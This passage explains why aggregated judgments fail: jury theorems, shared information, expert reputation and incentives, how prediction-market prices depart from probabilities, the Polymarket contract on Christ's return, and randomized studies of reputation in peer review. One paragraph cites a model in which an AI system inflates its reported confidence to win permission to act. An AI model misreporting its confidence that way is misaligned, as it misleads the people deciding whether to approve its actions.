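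If 101 doctors with the same 70% accuracy vote at the same time, without seeing one another's choices, the majority will be wrong only about 13 times in a million. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, which holds that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as a group grows, if its members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. The doctors in a cascade have just as much evidence between them, but they do worse because most of it never influences a visible choice.

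Secret voting stops people from copying each other, but it doesn't make their judgments independent. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, a study of collective decisions in animals, notes that small groups have often been the most accurate when members' opinions are correlated. Adding members helps at first because their separate errors cancel out. As the group grows, the information everyone shares increasingly decides the outcome.

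For example, suppose all the judges on a panel read the same newspaper, which is right on 60% of the questions they face. On each question, a judge has a 40% chance of following the newspaper and otherwise uses her own evidence, which is right 70% of the time. When the newspaper is right, each judge has an 82% chance of being right. When it is wrong, her chance falls to 42%, so a large panel will usually get the answer wrong too.

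Large groups can do badly even when people judge independently, if some questions mislead most of them. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, considered groups that face a mixture of easy and misleading questions. Their examples of misleading questions, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018), include elections with surprising results and sudden turns in financial markets. If each judge has a 90% chance of being right on four questions in five, but only a 40% chance on the fifth, a larger group gets more of the easy questions right and more of the misleading ones wrong. Five people with 90% accuracy are already right 99% of the time as a group, so adding more members mostly makes the group more likely to get the misleading questions wrong.

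These are the chances of a correct majority in all three examples:

| Number of judges | Independent evidence | Shared newspaper | Easy and misleading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 66% | 80% |
| 5 | 84% | 71% | 86% |
| 7 | 87% | 72% | 86% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 62% | 80% |

The numbers are invented for illustration, but Galesic and colleagues used simulations and mathematical analysis to show that moderate-sized groups often do best over a realistic range of tasks. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, puts the best size at around five to seven randomly chosen members for questions such as who will win an election or which diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms. In lecture slides, Galesic (2017) noted that real committees are often small too. Central bank boards have 5 to 12 members and juries in most countries have 6 to 15, although parliamentary committees commonly have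 20 to 40.

That is suggestive, but committees have other reasons to be small, such as the difficulty of scheduling meetings for many people. The finding also concerns majority votes. When a group instead averages its members' guesses about a quantity, a larger group always has a smaller error as long as it is diverse, according to Galesic's slides.

Even with votes, the trouble comes partly from looking only at which side won. In the newspaper example, a panel of 101 judges will typically split about 83 to 18 when the newspaper is right, but only about 59 to 42 when it is wrong. Someone who knew how the panel worked could bet on the minority whenever the vote was close. The large panel's votes contain more information than the small panel's, but the majority rule discards the extra information. Few outsiders would know enough about the panel to use the count this way.

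How people are connected can matter as much as how many there are. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who choose between two treatments, test whichever they currently think is better and share the results with their contacts. If everyone shares results with everyone else, a few unlucky early results can persuade the community to abandon the better treatment, and nobody then collects the evidence that would show the mistake. In a sparser network, some scientists don't hear about the bad results and keep testing. Zollman found that such communities took longer to agree but were more often right.

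Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later tested how widely this holds by varying the simulation's settings. They found that sparse networks had an advantage only when the problem was hard to learn about, for instance because the treatments were nearly equal, or because the community was small and each test produced little data. When evidence is plentiful, misleading early results soon lose their influence in any network. Zollman's result therefore matters for small fields with noisy evidence, but gives little reason to keep scientists apart in general. The animal study's findings are similarly mixed. Dividing a group into clusters loses information, which can improve decisions when shared information dominates them, but has no offsetting benefit when judgments are independent.

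### Sources that everyone trusts

Outsiders seldom see how a whole community votes and are more likely to consult one prominent source. *WebMD, And The Tragedy Of Legible Expertise*, a 2021 Astral Codex Ten essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, argues that the pressures that come with prominence can make a widely trusted source worse than an obscure one.

Alexander runs a small online database about psychiatric drugs. Readers ask him to add side effects they experienced or strengthen warnings, and he finds it hard to tell helpful suggestions from veiled threats. Each change would be harmless, but he worries that agreeing to enough of them would turn his database into something like WebMD, the large medical website. By his account, the blood thinner warfarin causes 40,000 emergency-room visits a year, yet he challenges anyone to tell from WebMD's lists of side effects whether warfarin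 or aspirin is more dangerous.

Alexander's explanation is that more useful advice would expose WebMD to lawsuits. If a piece of advice harms one reader in a million, a site with a million readers a day will soon be sued. He says his own site has "security by obscurity", because it will probably never have a million readers and he isn't rich enough to be worth suing.

He then applies the idea to the pandemic, when he often found that a blogger he trusted, such as Zvi Mowshowitz, had been right and public health officials had been wrong. Alexander argues that Mowshowitz only has to be right, while the director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also has to keep her job, and a director who neglects that will be replaced by someone who doesn't. He imagines her reading the same papers on airborne transmission as the blogger while a senator worries about industries in his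 state and a congressman threatens her job over an earlier mistake. She announces that the evidence isn't quite strong enough yet. Making Mowshowitz the director wouldn't help, since he would have to learn the same caution or offend people until the president dismissed him or suffered politically for keeping him.

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses a formal version of this conflict, in which an agent's report earns one reward for accuracy and another for the decision it leads to. One application is an AI system that reports its confidence to get permission to act, but the same logic applies to a human adviser. Suppose an adviser believes a project will succeed with probability p and reports r. She loses (r − p)² for inaccuracy and gains 0.09 if the client approves the project. The client wants to approve every project with at least a 50% chance of success.

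If the decision-maker approves every project reported at 50% or more, an adviser who believes the chance is 30% will report 50%, because the lie lowers her expected score by only 0.04 and approval is worth 0.09 to her. Any adviser who believes the chance is between 20% and 50% will do the same. If he raises the bar to 80%, an adviser who believes the chance is 50% would lose exactly 0.09 by reporting 80%, so only advisers at 50% or above will reach the bar. He then approves the right projects, although an adviser who believes the chance is 60% tells him it is 80%. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a bar of this kind works for any scoring rule that rewards honesty, as long as approval isn't worth too much to the adviser.

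This supports Alexander's claim that a statement with two purposes no longer simply reports what the speaker believes. It also shows that an audience can still make good decisions if it knows how much the speaker has to gain. But few people knew how much the CDC director's job depended on a statement about airborne transmission, or which answer would have made the job more secure.

Alexander admits that his impression that obscure sources do better may reflect selection bias. If 1,000 bloggers answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, we would expect about one of them to get all ten right and look like a genius. He replies that the same few bloggers kept being right, and that he had trusted them beforehand. That is a fair answer to the worry about coin-tossers, but he doesn't list the times these bloggers disagreed with officials, so readers can't tell how many of their failures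 he has forgotten.

Bloggers generally have a second aim too, because they want readers. A blogger whose audience enjoys hearing that the experts are wrong has a reason to find more examples. High standing also sometimes protects independence. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which experts with strong reputations are less likely to follow the herd, because they have more confidence in their own information and can better survive a mistake. This doesn't necessarily contradict Alexander, because a scientist with a major prize will still have it after an unpopular statement, while powerful people can remove a director. The pressure probably depends more on how easily someone can take a source's position away than on how many people trust the source.

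More importantly, Alexander concedes that his trust in Mowshowitz "doesn't scale". He trusts Mowshowitz because he has known him for ten years and they think in similar terms, but another reader will have just as much faith in a friend who says the coronavirus is fake. Alexander thinks that officials compare quite well with the average person who disagrees with them, and he guesses that the system for choosing experts almost always finds someone in the top half. His own household locked down two weeks before the official order, but most of its members' workplaces stayed open until the government closed them. Officials were a mediocre source, but everyone recognised them, so they could close workplaces that a better source known to a few friends could not.

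This is close to Levy's view that people use signs of expertise to extend the trust they already have. A stranger hasn't known the blogger for ten years, as Alexander has. If she trusts the blogger because she trusts Alexander, she still needs a reason to trust Alexander.

A follow-up essay on Astral Codex Ten gives another reason why outsiders may not hear what recognised experts think. A journalist told Alexander that reporters need experts to quote, but experts usually can't check how an article will use their words. A scientist who thinks a claim is probably false, though there are good points in its favour, may be quoted as if she thought everyone who believed it was an idiot. Experts therefore prefer to say things that will still sound reassuring if a reporter removes the qualifications. This is one journalist's account, but it fits the theory of reputational reporting, and it would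 make experts seem to agree more in newspapers than they do in private.

### Publishing the record

One way to help strangers recognise good judgment is to display people's track records. A reader of Alexander's essays proposed a browser tool that would show, whenever a news article quoted an expert, how accurate her past predictions had been and how often she agreed with major institutions and other experts. Each public figure would also have a page showing who had reached the right answer first. The reader hoped that officials' reputations, and eventually their jobs, would depend more on being right early.

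Publishing how often an expert disagrees with her colleagues could backfire, because it gives her one more reason to agree with them, whatever her private evidence shows. A record of accuracy avoids that problem, but only if it takes the difficulty of the questions into account. Scoring 65% on questions that divide the experts evenly is much more impressive than scoring 95% on questions that almost everyone gets right. A better measure would follow Hanson's idea of a fair reward and count only how far each person improved on the general opinion at the time.

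Another reader objected that people could build up a good record and then use it to get a false claim believed. Suppose an expert has been right about 95 easy questions out of 100 and then makes a claim about her pet subject that she knows is false. A listener who judges her by her record alone, and who started at even odds, will be 95% sure that the claim is true. When the truth comes out, her record falls only from 95% to 94%. If the claim can't be checked for twenty years, her record may not suffer at all.

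She could also avoid the penalty for being wrong by making a conditional prediction. The reader's example was a claim that if Elon Musk got a rocket to Mars in 2021, the government would stop vaccinating people against COVID. Anyone sure the rocket wouldn't get there could say this safely, because the prediction would never count as wrong.

Keeping separate scores for separate fields would help. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, does this, so good answers about software don't make someone look like an authority on raising children. But someone still has to decide how broad each field should be. If fields are too broad, an expert in one programming language will look like an expert in another, and if they are too narrow, few people will have a record worth consulting. Separate scores also don't help when an expert builds her reputation on easy questions in her own field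 and then relies on it to be believed on a hard one.

The same reader thought that even a record open to this abuse would be better than a diploma or a newspaper job, which can give someone authority for life without anyone counting their mistakes. That seems right for experts who often make predictions that others can check. But to deter the occasional valuable lie, the penalty would have to grow with what the speaker stood to gain, and a simple tally of right and wrong answers penalizes every mistake equally.

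## Theory: when market odds equal a probability

Moving the price in a betting market takes money, so market odds may be harder to distort than a reputation. But the price at which trading settles need not be a probability.

### What a price reveals about beliefs

Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, asked what traders must believe if a contract sells at a given price. His traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their expected winnings. Suppose they also have equal budgets, and none is big enough to move the price alone. Each can buy a "Yes" contract, which pays $1 if the event happens, or a "No" contract, which pays $1 if it doesn't. The two prices add to $1, and there are no fees or delays.

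If "Yes" costs 70 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 71% expects a profit on every contract, so he spends his whole budget on "Yes". A trader who thinks the chance is 69% spends her whole budget on "No" at 30 cents. With $210 each, he gets 300 contracts and she gets 700. Every "Yes" needs a matching "No", so the market balances only if there are seven people like him for every three like her. At a price π, therefore,

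π = the share of traders who think the chance is higher than π.

At a price of 70 cents, 70% of traders think the chance is above 70%, but how far above can't be inferred from the price. If those traders put it barely above 70% and everyone else thinks the event is impossible, the mean belief is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If they are certain it will happen and everyone else puts the chance just below 70%, the mean is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. For a price of π dollars, the mean belief can lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π². This range is widest at 50 cents, from 25% to 75%, and narrows as the price approaches zero or one dollar. At 95 cents, it is 90% to almost 100%.

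Only an unusual crowd would produce those extremes, but ordinary disagreement can also move the price away from the mean belief. Suppose traders' beliefs are spread evenly between 60% and 100%, so the mean is 80%. The market balances at 71 cents, because 71% of traders believe the probability is higher than that. If traders are right on average, events whose contracts trade at 71 cents will happen 80% of the time. For an unlikely event, with beliefs spread evenly between 0% and 40%, the price is 29 cents and the mean is 20%. This is the *favourite–longshot bias*, in which prices are too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones. It appears here even though the traders' errors cancel out. Manski notes that Mukhtar Ali found the same condition for two-horse races in 1977 and suggested that it might explain the bias at racetracks.

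Real traders also look at the price and adjust their beliefs. Manski shows that this does not change the price, as long as nobody's belief moves from one side of the price to the other. If everyone in the 70-cent market moved halfway towards 70%, the same people would still buy "Yes" and "No". The mean belief would then have to lie between 59.5% and 80.5%, so a price is a better guide to what traders think once they have learned from it.

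Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called an early draft of Manski's paper "something of a red herring". It argued that supporters of prediction markets had claimed only that the price was a good predictor of the event, perhaps the best available, not that it equalled the mean belief. It added that Manski had offered no better way to combine what traders know. The reply is partly right, because an outsider wants to know whether the event will happen, not what traders think. But a good average record doesn't show whether today's price is reliable, and Manski's model gives a reason to expect the price to err in a known direction even when traders are well informed.

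### Why the rich count for more

In Manski's model, traders bet everything they have on the slightest advantage. A more cautious trader who thought the chance was 71% would stake a little at 70 cents and much more at 50 cents. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) showed that with one kind of caution, the price exactly equals the traders' mean belief.

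They assume that traders have logarithmic utility. Such a trader cares about percentage changes in his wealth, so doubling it is as good as halving it is bad. Suppose he has wealth y, believes that the event has probability q, and buys x contracts at price π. He ends up with y + x(1 − π) if the event happens and y − xπ if it doesn't, so he chooses the x that maximises

q × log(y + x(1 − π)) + (1 − q) × log(y − xπ).

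The solution is

x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π)).

If x is negative, he bets against the event. The size of his bet grows in proportion to his wealth and to the gap between his belief and the price. Bets for and against have to match, so all the x's must add up to zero, and that happens only when

π = total of (wealth × belief) / total wealth.

The price is the mean of traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If wealth is unrelated to belief, this equals the simple mean.

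Suppose Lena thinks the chance is 30% and Omar thinks it is 50%, and each has $100. Grace thinks it is 60% and has $1,800. The price is (30 + 50 + 1,080) / 2,000 = 58 cents, while the simple mean of their beliefs is 47%. At that price, Grace buys about 148 contracts. Lena takes the other side of about 115 of them, and Omar takes the other side of about 33. Lena and Omar both think the price is too high, but together they have only a tenth of the money.

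Whether this makes the price better or worse depends on how Grace got rich. The formula for x implies that if the event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by q/π. Lena drops to $52, Omar drops to $86 and Grace rises to $1,862. This is Bayes' rule applied to people instead of hypotheses. If a trader gave the actual outcome a higher chance than the market did, their influence over later prices grows by the same factor as their wealth. After many bets, wealth becomes a kind of track record, without anyone having to compile one. Wolfers and Zitzewitz therefore suggest that the wealth-weighted mean may be the more accurate one if people who judge well grow richer over time.

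The process is slow, though. Suppose Grace inherited her money and always says 60% about things that happen half the time, while Omar correctly says 50%. He would typically need about 140 such bets to catch up with her. A market in election results or scientific claims may not offer that many in a lifetime, and people who made their money elsewhere keep joining.

Traders may not have logarithmic utility either. If they are bolder than that, prices tend to be closer to 50% than the mean belief is, as in Manski's model. If they are more cautious, prices tend to be closer to 0 or 100%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated the gap between price and mean belief for several attitudes to risk. When traders' beliefs cover a range of 10 percentage points, the gap is typically less than one point, although it is larger for Manski's risk-neutral traders. It grows as beliefs spread out and as the price approaches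 $0 or $1.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz use the 2004 American presidential election as their example from a real market. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, and about 62% of people in opinion polls thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. The two economists looked for smooth distributions of belief that fit both facts. The mean belief was between 54% and 59% under every attitude to risk they tried, including the one Manski assumed. Manski's bound alone would have allowed a mean anywhere from 30% to 80%.

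Wolfers and Zitzewitz also compared prices for American football games with the beliefs of entrants in a free forecasting contest, who had stated a probability for each game. The prices were close to the mean belief. Where the two differed, the prices were further from 50%, the opposite of what one would expect from Manski's model. However, the contest entrants weren't the people trading, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz don't claim to have measured traders' attitudes to risk reliably.

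Wolfers and Zitzewitz call Manski's model a worst case. Manski accepts their result for logarithmic utility, but concludes that in general the price depends on the combination of traders' beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk. They agree about the mathematics but dispute how often real markets resemble the worst case. Wolfers and Zitzewitz have the stronger argument for prices between about 20 and 80 cents, when traders don't disagree wildly.

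A price that exactly equals the traders' mean belief may still differ from the chance of the event. If all the traders read the same misleading newspaper, the average will include its error. The average can also be too close to 50%. Suppose two traders start at 50%, and each then receives an independent signal, correct 70% of the time, that the event will happen. Each now believes 70%, and so does their average, but someone who had seen both signals would put the chance at 84%.

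Traders can fix part of this by working out from the price what others must know. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, describe a later model by Ottaviani and Sørensen in which every trader makes this inference correctly, but the price still reacts too little to new information and stays too close to 50%.

### Errors not worth correcting

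The theory so far assumes that anyone who disagrees with the price can bet against it at no cost beyond the stake. *The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets* (Rothschild and Pennock, 2014) lists several costs that make real contracts worth less to a trader, including fees, the return the money could earn elsewhere, and the risk that the other party won't pay.

Fees are the easiest to calculate. Kalshi, an American exchange, publishes a standard formula for the fee on C contracts at price π:

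fee = 0.07 × C × π × (1 − π), rounded up to the next cent.

The fee is 1.75 cents a contract at a price of 50 cents, and 0.63 cents at 10 or 90 cents. Kalshi charges nothing at settlement, so a buyer who holds the contract to the end pays only once. At 50 cents, he can expect a profit from "Yes" only if he thinks the chance is above 51.75%, and from "No" only if he thinks it is below 48.25%. A trader whose estimate lies between those figures has no reason to trade, so he doesn't move the price. If he plans to sell before settlement, he pays a second fee, which makes this range about twice as wide.

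For most readers of the odds, an error of a cent or two hardly matters when the price is near 50 cents. It would matter much more near the ends, where a 3% chance is three times a 1% chance, but Kalshi's fee is almost zero there. A flat fee would not shrink in this way. InGame, a publication that covers the betting industry, describes an earlier Kalshi rule under which people who posted offers in some markets paid a flat 0.25 cents a contract, which is trivial at 50 cents but a quarter of the stake at 1 cent. Rounding has a similar effect on tiny trades today. Someone who buys a single contract for 1 cent pays a fee of 1 cent, which doubles his cost.

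A trader's time can cost more than the fee. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and careful research would show that the chance is 53%. After the fee, the researcher expects to make 1.25 cents per contract, or $12.50 on a thousand. If the research takes a day and only a thousand contracts are on offer at that price, nobody will do it for the money, and the price will stay wrong until someone finds the answer by accident.

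### Money that has to wait

Long waits make the gap between market odds and probability wider and lopsided. Werner Antweiler called the cause a "money-at-risk asymmetry" in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, and Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, explains it with cheap contracts. Suppose the true chance of an event is 20%. If "Yes" costs 18 cents, a buyer pays 18 cents for a contract worth 20, an expected return of 2/18 = 11.1%. If "Yes" costs 22 cents, correcting the price means buying "No" for 78 cents when it is worth 80, an expected return of 2/78 = 2.6%. The error is two cents in both cases, but correcting the high price ties up more than four times as much money.

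Now suppose traders could earn 5% elsewhere while they wait. They will buy "Yes" whenever it costs less than 19 cents, but will bet against it only when it costs more than 23.8 cents. The price can therefore be almost four cents too high but only one cent too low. The same reasoning applies to a likely event with "Yes" and "No" exchanged, so its price tends to be too low.

Page and Clemen reached a similar conclusion by adding time to Manski's model. Suppose a dollar invested elsewhere would grow to b by the time the contract settles. A trader who buys "Yes" at price π gives up πb and expects to receive q, his probability for the event, so he buys only if q > πb. A trader who buys "No" gives up (1 − π)b and expects 1 − q, so she buys only if q < 1 − (1 − π)b. Anyone whose q falls between these two limits stays out.

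The next table compares these limits, for money that could earn 4% a year elsewhere, with those Kalshi's fee alone sets. It shows the beliefs at which a trader would do nothing.

| Price of "Yes" | Fee, no wait | One-year wait, no fee | Five-year wait, no fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 9.4% to 10.6% | 6.4% to 10.4% | 0% to 12.2% |
| 50 cents | 48.25% to 51.75% | 48% to 52% | 39.2% to 60.8% |
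| 90 cents | 89.4% to 90.6% | 89.6% to 93.6% | 87.8% to 100% |

If a contract pays a dollar in five years, even a trader who is certain that the event will happen won't pay 90 cents for it, because the same money would grow to more than a dollar elsewhere. This problem would have been much worse for Hanson's century-long contract on continental drift if the bank had held the stakes in cash.

Traders who stay out can also move the price. At a price of 80 cents and a one-year wait, people who put the probability between 80% and 83.2% stop buying "Yes", while only those who put it between 79.2% and 80% stop buying "No". Far more "Yes" buyers may therefore drop out, which pushes the price towards 50%. Page and Clemen prove that a small cost of waiting has this effect when beliefs cluster symmetrically around a single peak. If beliefs were spread evenly around the price, the effect would vanish,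 because a dollar buys four times as many "No" contracts as "Yes" contracts, which would offset the smaller number of "No" buyers dropping out.

The favourite–longshot bias can also arise without a wait for settlement. Burgi, Deng and Whelan reproduce the pattern in Kalshi's prices with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overstate small probabilities. A biased price is therefore weak evidence that waiting caused the bias, unless the bias grows with the time left to settlement.

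These calculations assume that traders hold their contracts to the end, but in practice they can sell whenever they find a buyer. Someone who expects others to notice an error in the odds next week ties up her money for a week instead of five years. But she then relies on those others being willing to tie up their own money for the remaining time.

Antweiler proposed that the exchange invest the money it holds and pass on the returns. According to Maresca, Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket, a rival exchange that runs on cryptocurrency, followed in September 2025. In his simulation, interest restored most of the accuracy lost to long waits. But interest is paid on a position's current value, so a trader who pays $500 for contracts that then fall to $250 earns interest on only $250. Someone who would otherwise have bought shares may also want more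 than a savings rate.

### A certain dollar that costs 96 cents

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, put the cost of waiting directly into the price:

price = probability × discount factor.

The discount factor is what traders would pay today for a dollar that is sure to arrive at settlement. If they want a return of 4% a year and settlement is a year away, the discount factor is 1/1.04, or about 0.96, so a contract that is certain to pay 1 dollar costs about 96 cents. The difference of about 4 cents is the *settlement discount*, the part of a contract's shortfall below 1 dollar that is due to the wait rather than to doubt about whether the contract will pay.

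If the contract costs 90 cents instead, the probability is 0.90 × 1.04 = 93.6%. Of the missing 10 cents, 6.4 reflect doubt and 3.6 reflect the wait. The price alone isn't enough to calculate this split, because it also depends on the return traders want. Gebele and Matthes estimate that return from contracts whose outcome hardly anyone doubts, and on Polymarket they find discounts that vary with the length of the wait.

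Traders want a return that covers more than interest, so no single interest rate will convert every price into a probability. They may need the cash for something else, or fear that the exchange will fail or settle the contract wrongly. On Polymarket, winners have to wait for their money even after everyone knows the result. Someone has to propose an outcome, others have two hours to challenge it, and a dispute can go to a vote. A contract bought for 99.9 cents two days before it pays $1 gains only a tenth of a cent, but that is a return of about 20% a year.

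Applying the equation to both sides of a bet also creates a problem. Suppose an event has a 50% chance and the discount factor is 0.96. The equation prices "Yes" and "No" at 48 cents each, or 96 cents for the pair. But on an exchange where a trader can hand in one of each and immediately get a dollar back, the pair can't cost less than a dollar for long. At even odds, each contract therefore stays near 50 cents, and the cost of waiting mainly reduces trading. When one side is almost certain to win, its holders put up nearly all the money and so bear nearly all the cost of waiting. Their contract sells at a discount, and the opposite one must sell for correspondingly more than its chance of winning is worth. For example, if "No" is certain to win but costs 96 cents, "Yes" costs 4 cents even though it has no chance.

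Exchanges can shrink the discount by releasing money early. Suppose a trader in a three-candidate race holds "No" on A and "No" on B. If A or B wins, she gets 1 dollar, and if C wins, she gets 2. She is sure of at least 1 dollar, so the exchange can give it to her now and leave her with a "Yes" on C, which pays the second dollar if C wins. Gebele and Matthes describe a feature of this kind on Polymarket and find smaller discounts where it applies.

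### Three cents on the return of Jesus Christ

On 24 March 2025, traders on Polymarket could buy a "Yes" contract for about 3 cents that would pay 1 dollar if Jesus Christ returned that year, or a "No" contract for about 97 cents that would pay 1 dollar if he didn't. A trader who was certain that he wouldn't return could buy "No" and gain 3.1% by 31 December, 282 days later, or about 4.0% a year. US Treasury bills paid about the same, with no risk that a cryptocurrency exchange would fail. So even traders who were certain had little reason to push the price of "Yes" lower.

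In his essay *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* (2025), the alignment researcher Eric Neyman pointed out that a trader who wanted to bring the contract's "Yes" price down to 1% would have had to lock up more than $1 million until the end of the year to make about $13,000. That explains why people didn't rush to bet on "No". It is harder to explain why anyone paid 3 cents for "Yes", since every "No" contract needs someone holding "Yes".

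Neyman rejected three obvious explanations for why people were buying. The buyers might sincerely think there was a 3% chance, but people who profess such beliefs rarely bet on them. They might expect Polymarket to settle the contract wrongly, but he thought the company had too much reputation to lose. Or they might be joking, but several had spent hundreds of dollars.

His friend Jesse Richardson, who trades on Polymarket, suggested a fourth explanation, that "Yes" buyers were betting that "No" holders would later want their cash back. Suppose a holder paid 97 cents for "No", and in November he sees another contract that costs 50 cents and that he thinks is worth 60. If he sells his "No" for 94 cents, he loses 3 cents, but he expects to make about 19 cents by putting the 94 cents into the other contract. If many holders do the same, "No" falls to 94 cents and "Yes" rises to 6. Even if everyone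 involved is certain that Jesus is not coming back, a trader who bought "Yes" at 3 cents has then doubled her money.

She doesn't need to be confident of this. If the price will either reach 6 cents, where she sells, or never rise before the contract expires, she breaks even when the two outcomes are equally likely. Buyers of "Yes" and "No" can agree completely about the Second Coming but disagree about how badly traders will want cash in November.

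Neyman's precedent was the 2024 presidential election. A week before the vote, a contract on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky, a safe Republican state, cost about 0.3 cents. On election day it cost about 1.5 cents, because people who had bet against her wanted money for other election bets. Anyone who had bought at the lower price could sell for five times as much, even though Harris's chances had not improved. In June of that year, the Democrats' market odds in Kentucky were 6.5%, while Neyman thought their real chance was about 1%. By his estimate, traders were passing up a fairly safe return of 16% a year to keep their cash free.

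One reader objected that cheap borrowing would remove the effect. A "No" holder who needs cash could borrow from a bank against his nearly certain dollar instead of selling at a loss, and banks have so much more money than Polymarket that the extra demand would hardly raise interest rates. This is right in principle, but cheap borrowing was not available in practice. Neyman notes that moving money into Polymarket took days, required cryptocurrency and was illegal for Americans, and that good opportunities often disappeared within minutes.

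Borrowing would also solve only half the problem. It would stop the price of "Yes" from jumping whenever traders were short of cash, so Richardson's "Yes" buyers would have no jumps to bet on. But if the bank charged 4% a year, a "No" that was certain to pay a dollar would still be worth only about 97 cents in March. To bring it up to a dollar, Polymarket would have to pay interest on the money it held, as several of Neyman's readers proposed.

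Other readers explained the 3 cents differently. Polymarket rewards people who post offers to trade, and for contracts below 10 cents it requires them to post offers on both sides. A trader could therefore bid for "Yes" just to collect the reward, with no view on whether Jesus would return or whether demand for cash would rise. One commenter relayed the account of a successful trader who said he knew the largest "Yes" holders and that both the rewards and the demand for cash played a part. That account is second-hand, and nobody has shown how much each contributed. Some readers also thought Neyman worried too little about contracts being settled wrongly, and cited one on a minerals deal with Ukraine that paid out on "Yes" although no deal had happened. In 2026, according to Gizmodo, traders pushed up the odds on Christ's return to win a side bet on the odds themselves.

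The contract settled as "No". Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that people bet about $3.3 million on it over the year.

Its price history can't show how much of the 3 cents was doubt. The cost of waiting shrinks as December approaches, and so would the chance of a return, because fewer days remain for it to happen. Either way, the price of "Yes" should slide towards zero.

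A better test is to compare the contract's price with the price of one whose outcome is certain. Neyman suggested a contract that would settle as "No" at the end of 2025 whatever happened, so its price would depend only on how much traders wanted their money sooner. If "No" costs 97 cents on that contract and 90 cents on a real question with the same closing date, the chance of "No" on the real question is about 90/97, or 93%. The comparison works only if both contracts have the same fees, interest and rewards.

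## Controlled experiments: changing the sign and holding quality fixed

Neyman's comparison contract would have isolated the cost of waiting by keeping everything else about the bet the same. Researchers have run experiments with the same design on reputations and prices. They take one manuscript, comment, song or market, change only the sign that people see, and decide at random who sees which version. If the groups' judgments differ by more than chance would explain, the sign must be the reason, because they all judged the same thing.

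Ordinary records often can't separate the effect of a sign from the effect of the quality it is supposed to indicate. A comment with many up-votes may attract more because readers follow the crowd or because it is good, and the vote totals look the same either way. The pass-mark studies of high-school diplomas addressed this problem by comparing students who narrowly passed with students who narrowly failed, a difference due largely to luck. An experimenter can change the sign directly while holding quality fixed.

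These experiments measure how much a sign influences people, but not how much it should. Ignoring a good sign would also be a mistake. The results are easiest to interpret when the experimenter assigned the sign at random, because she then knows it is worthless.

### One manuscript, two authors

The economist Vernon Smith won a Nobel prize in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar at the end of 2021. Sabiou Inoua, a junior researcher at the same university, had 42. The two wrote a finance paper together, which *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used to measure how far an author's name affects peer review. A finance journal sent reviewers the paper with only Smith's name on it, only Inoua's, or neither. Nobody had posted the paper online, so reviewers couldn't look up who had written it.

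The editor invited 3,299 researchers to review a paper. Some invitations named an author, and naming Smith made people more willing to review. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named no one, and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

The main comparison uses 313 reviewers who had all agreed to an invitation without a name, so Smith's fame could not have attracted a different kind of reviewer. They first saw a name, if there was one, on the manuscript. These were their recommendations:

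| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Suppose an editor sent the paper to two reviewers and kept it under consideration only if neither recommended rejection. If the reviewers judged independently at these rates, the paper would pass 60% of the time under Smith's name, 27% with no name and 12% under Inoua's. Passing the first round matters at this journal, which eventually published 93% of the papers it asked authors to revise after that round.

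Reviewers who saw Smith's name also thought the data supported the conclusions better, and even that the figures and tables were more appropriate. They had little to gain by flattering him, since he would never learn who they were. Huber and colleagues think the reviewers most likely assumed that a paper by Smith must be good. Highly cited reviewers were no less affected than the others.

A reviewer could defend giving weight to the author's name, since she can't check every step and a Nobel laureate is probably less likely to have made a careless error. But the editor already knows who wrote the paper and wants to learn what the reviewer found in it. If her report partly reflects Smith's reputation, an editor who reads it as an independent opinion counts that reputation twice. Goldman's problem of the disciple is the same, except that the disciple defers to a master rather than to a reputation.

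The experiment had no independent measure of the paper's quality, so we can't tell which group came closest to the right verdict. It also used only one paper and two authors with an extreme gap in reputation. A professor with 5,000 citations would presumably have a smaller advantage. The reviewers knew they were in a study of peer review, though not what it was testing, and being in a study may have made them more careful than usual.

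In ordinary reviewing, people often see the author's name before they agree to review a paper, and this reduces the penalty for being unknown. Reviewers who accepted the paper knowing it was Inoua's were less harsh than those who learned his name later. Inoua still did worse with these reviewers than an anonymous author did, but the difference could be due to chance. Smith's advantage over an anonymous author remained large.

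### One random vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, used a sign that, unlike Smith's name, contained no real information. The experiment ran for five months on a news site, similar to Reddit, where readers vote each other's comments up or down. The site gave a fake first vote to some new comments, chosen at random. According to a news report that Observatório da Imprensa republished, 4,049 comments got an up-vote and 1,942 got a down-vote. The rest of the 101,281 comments in the experiment got neither.

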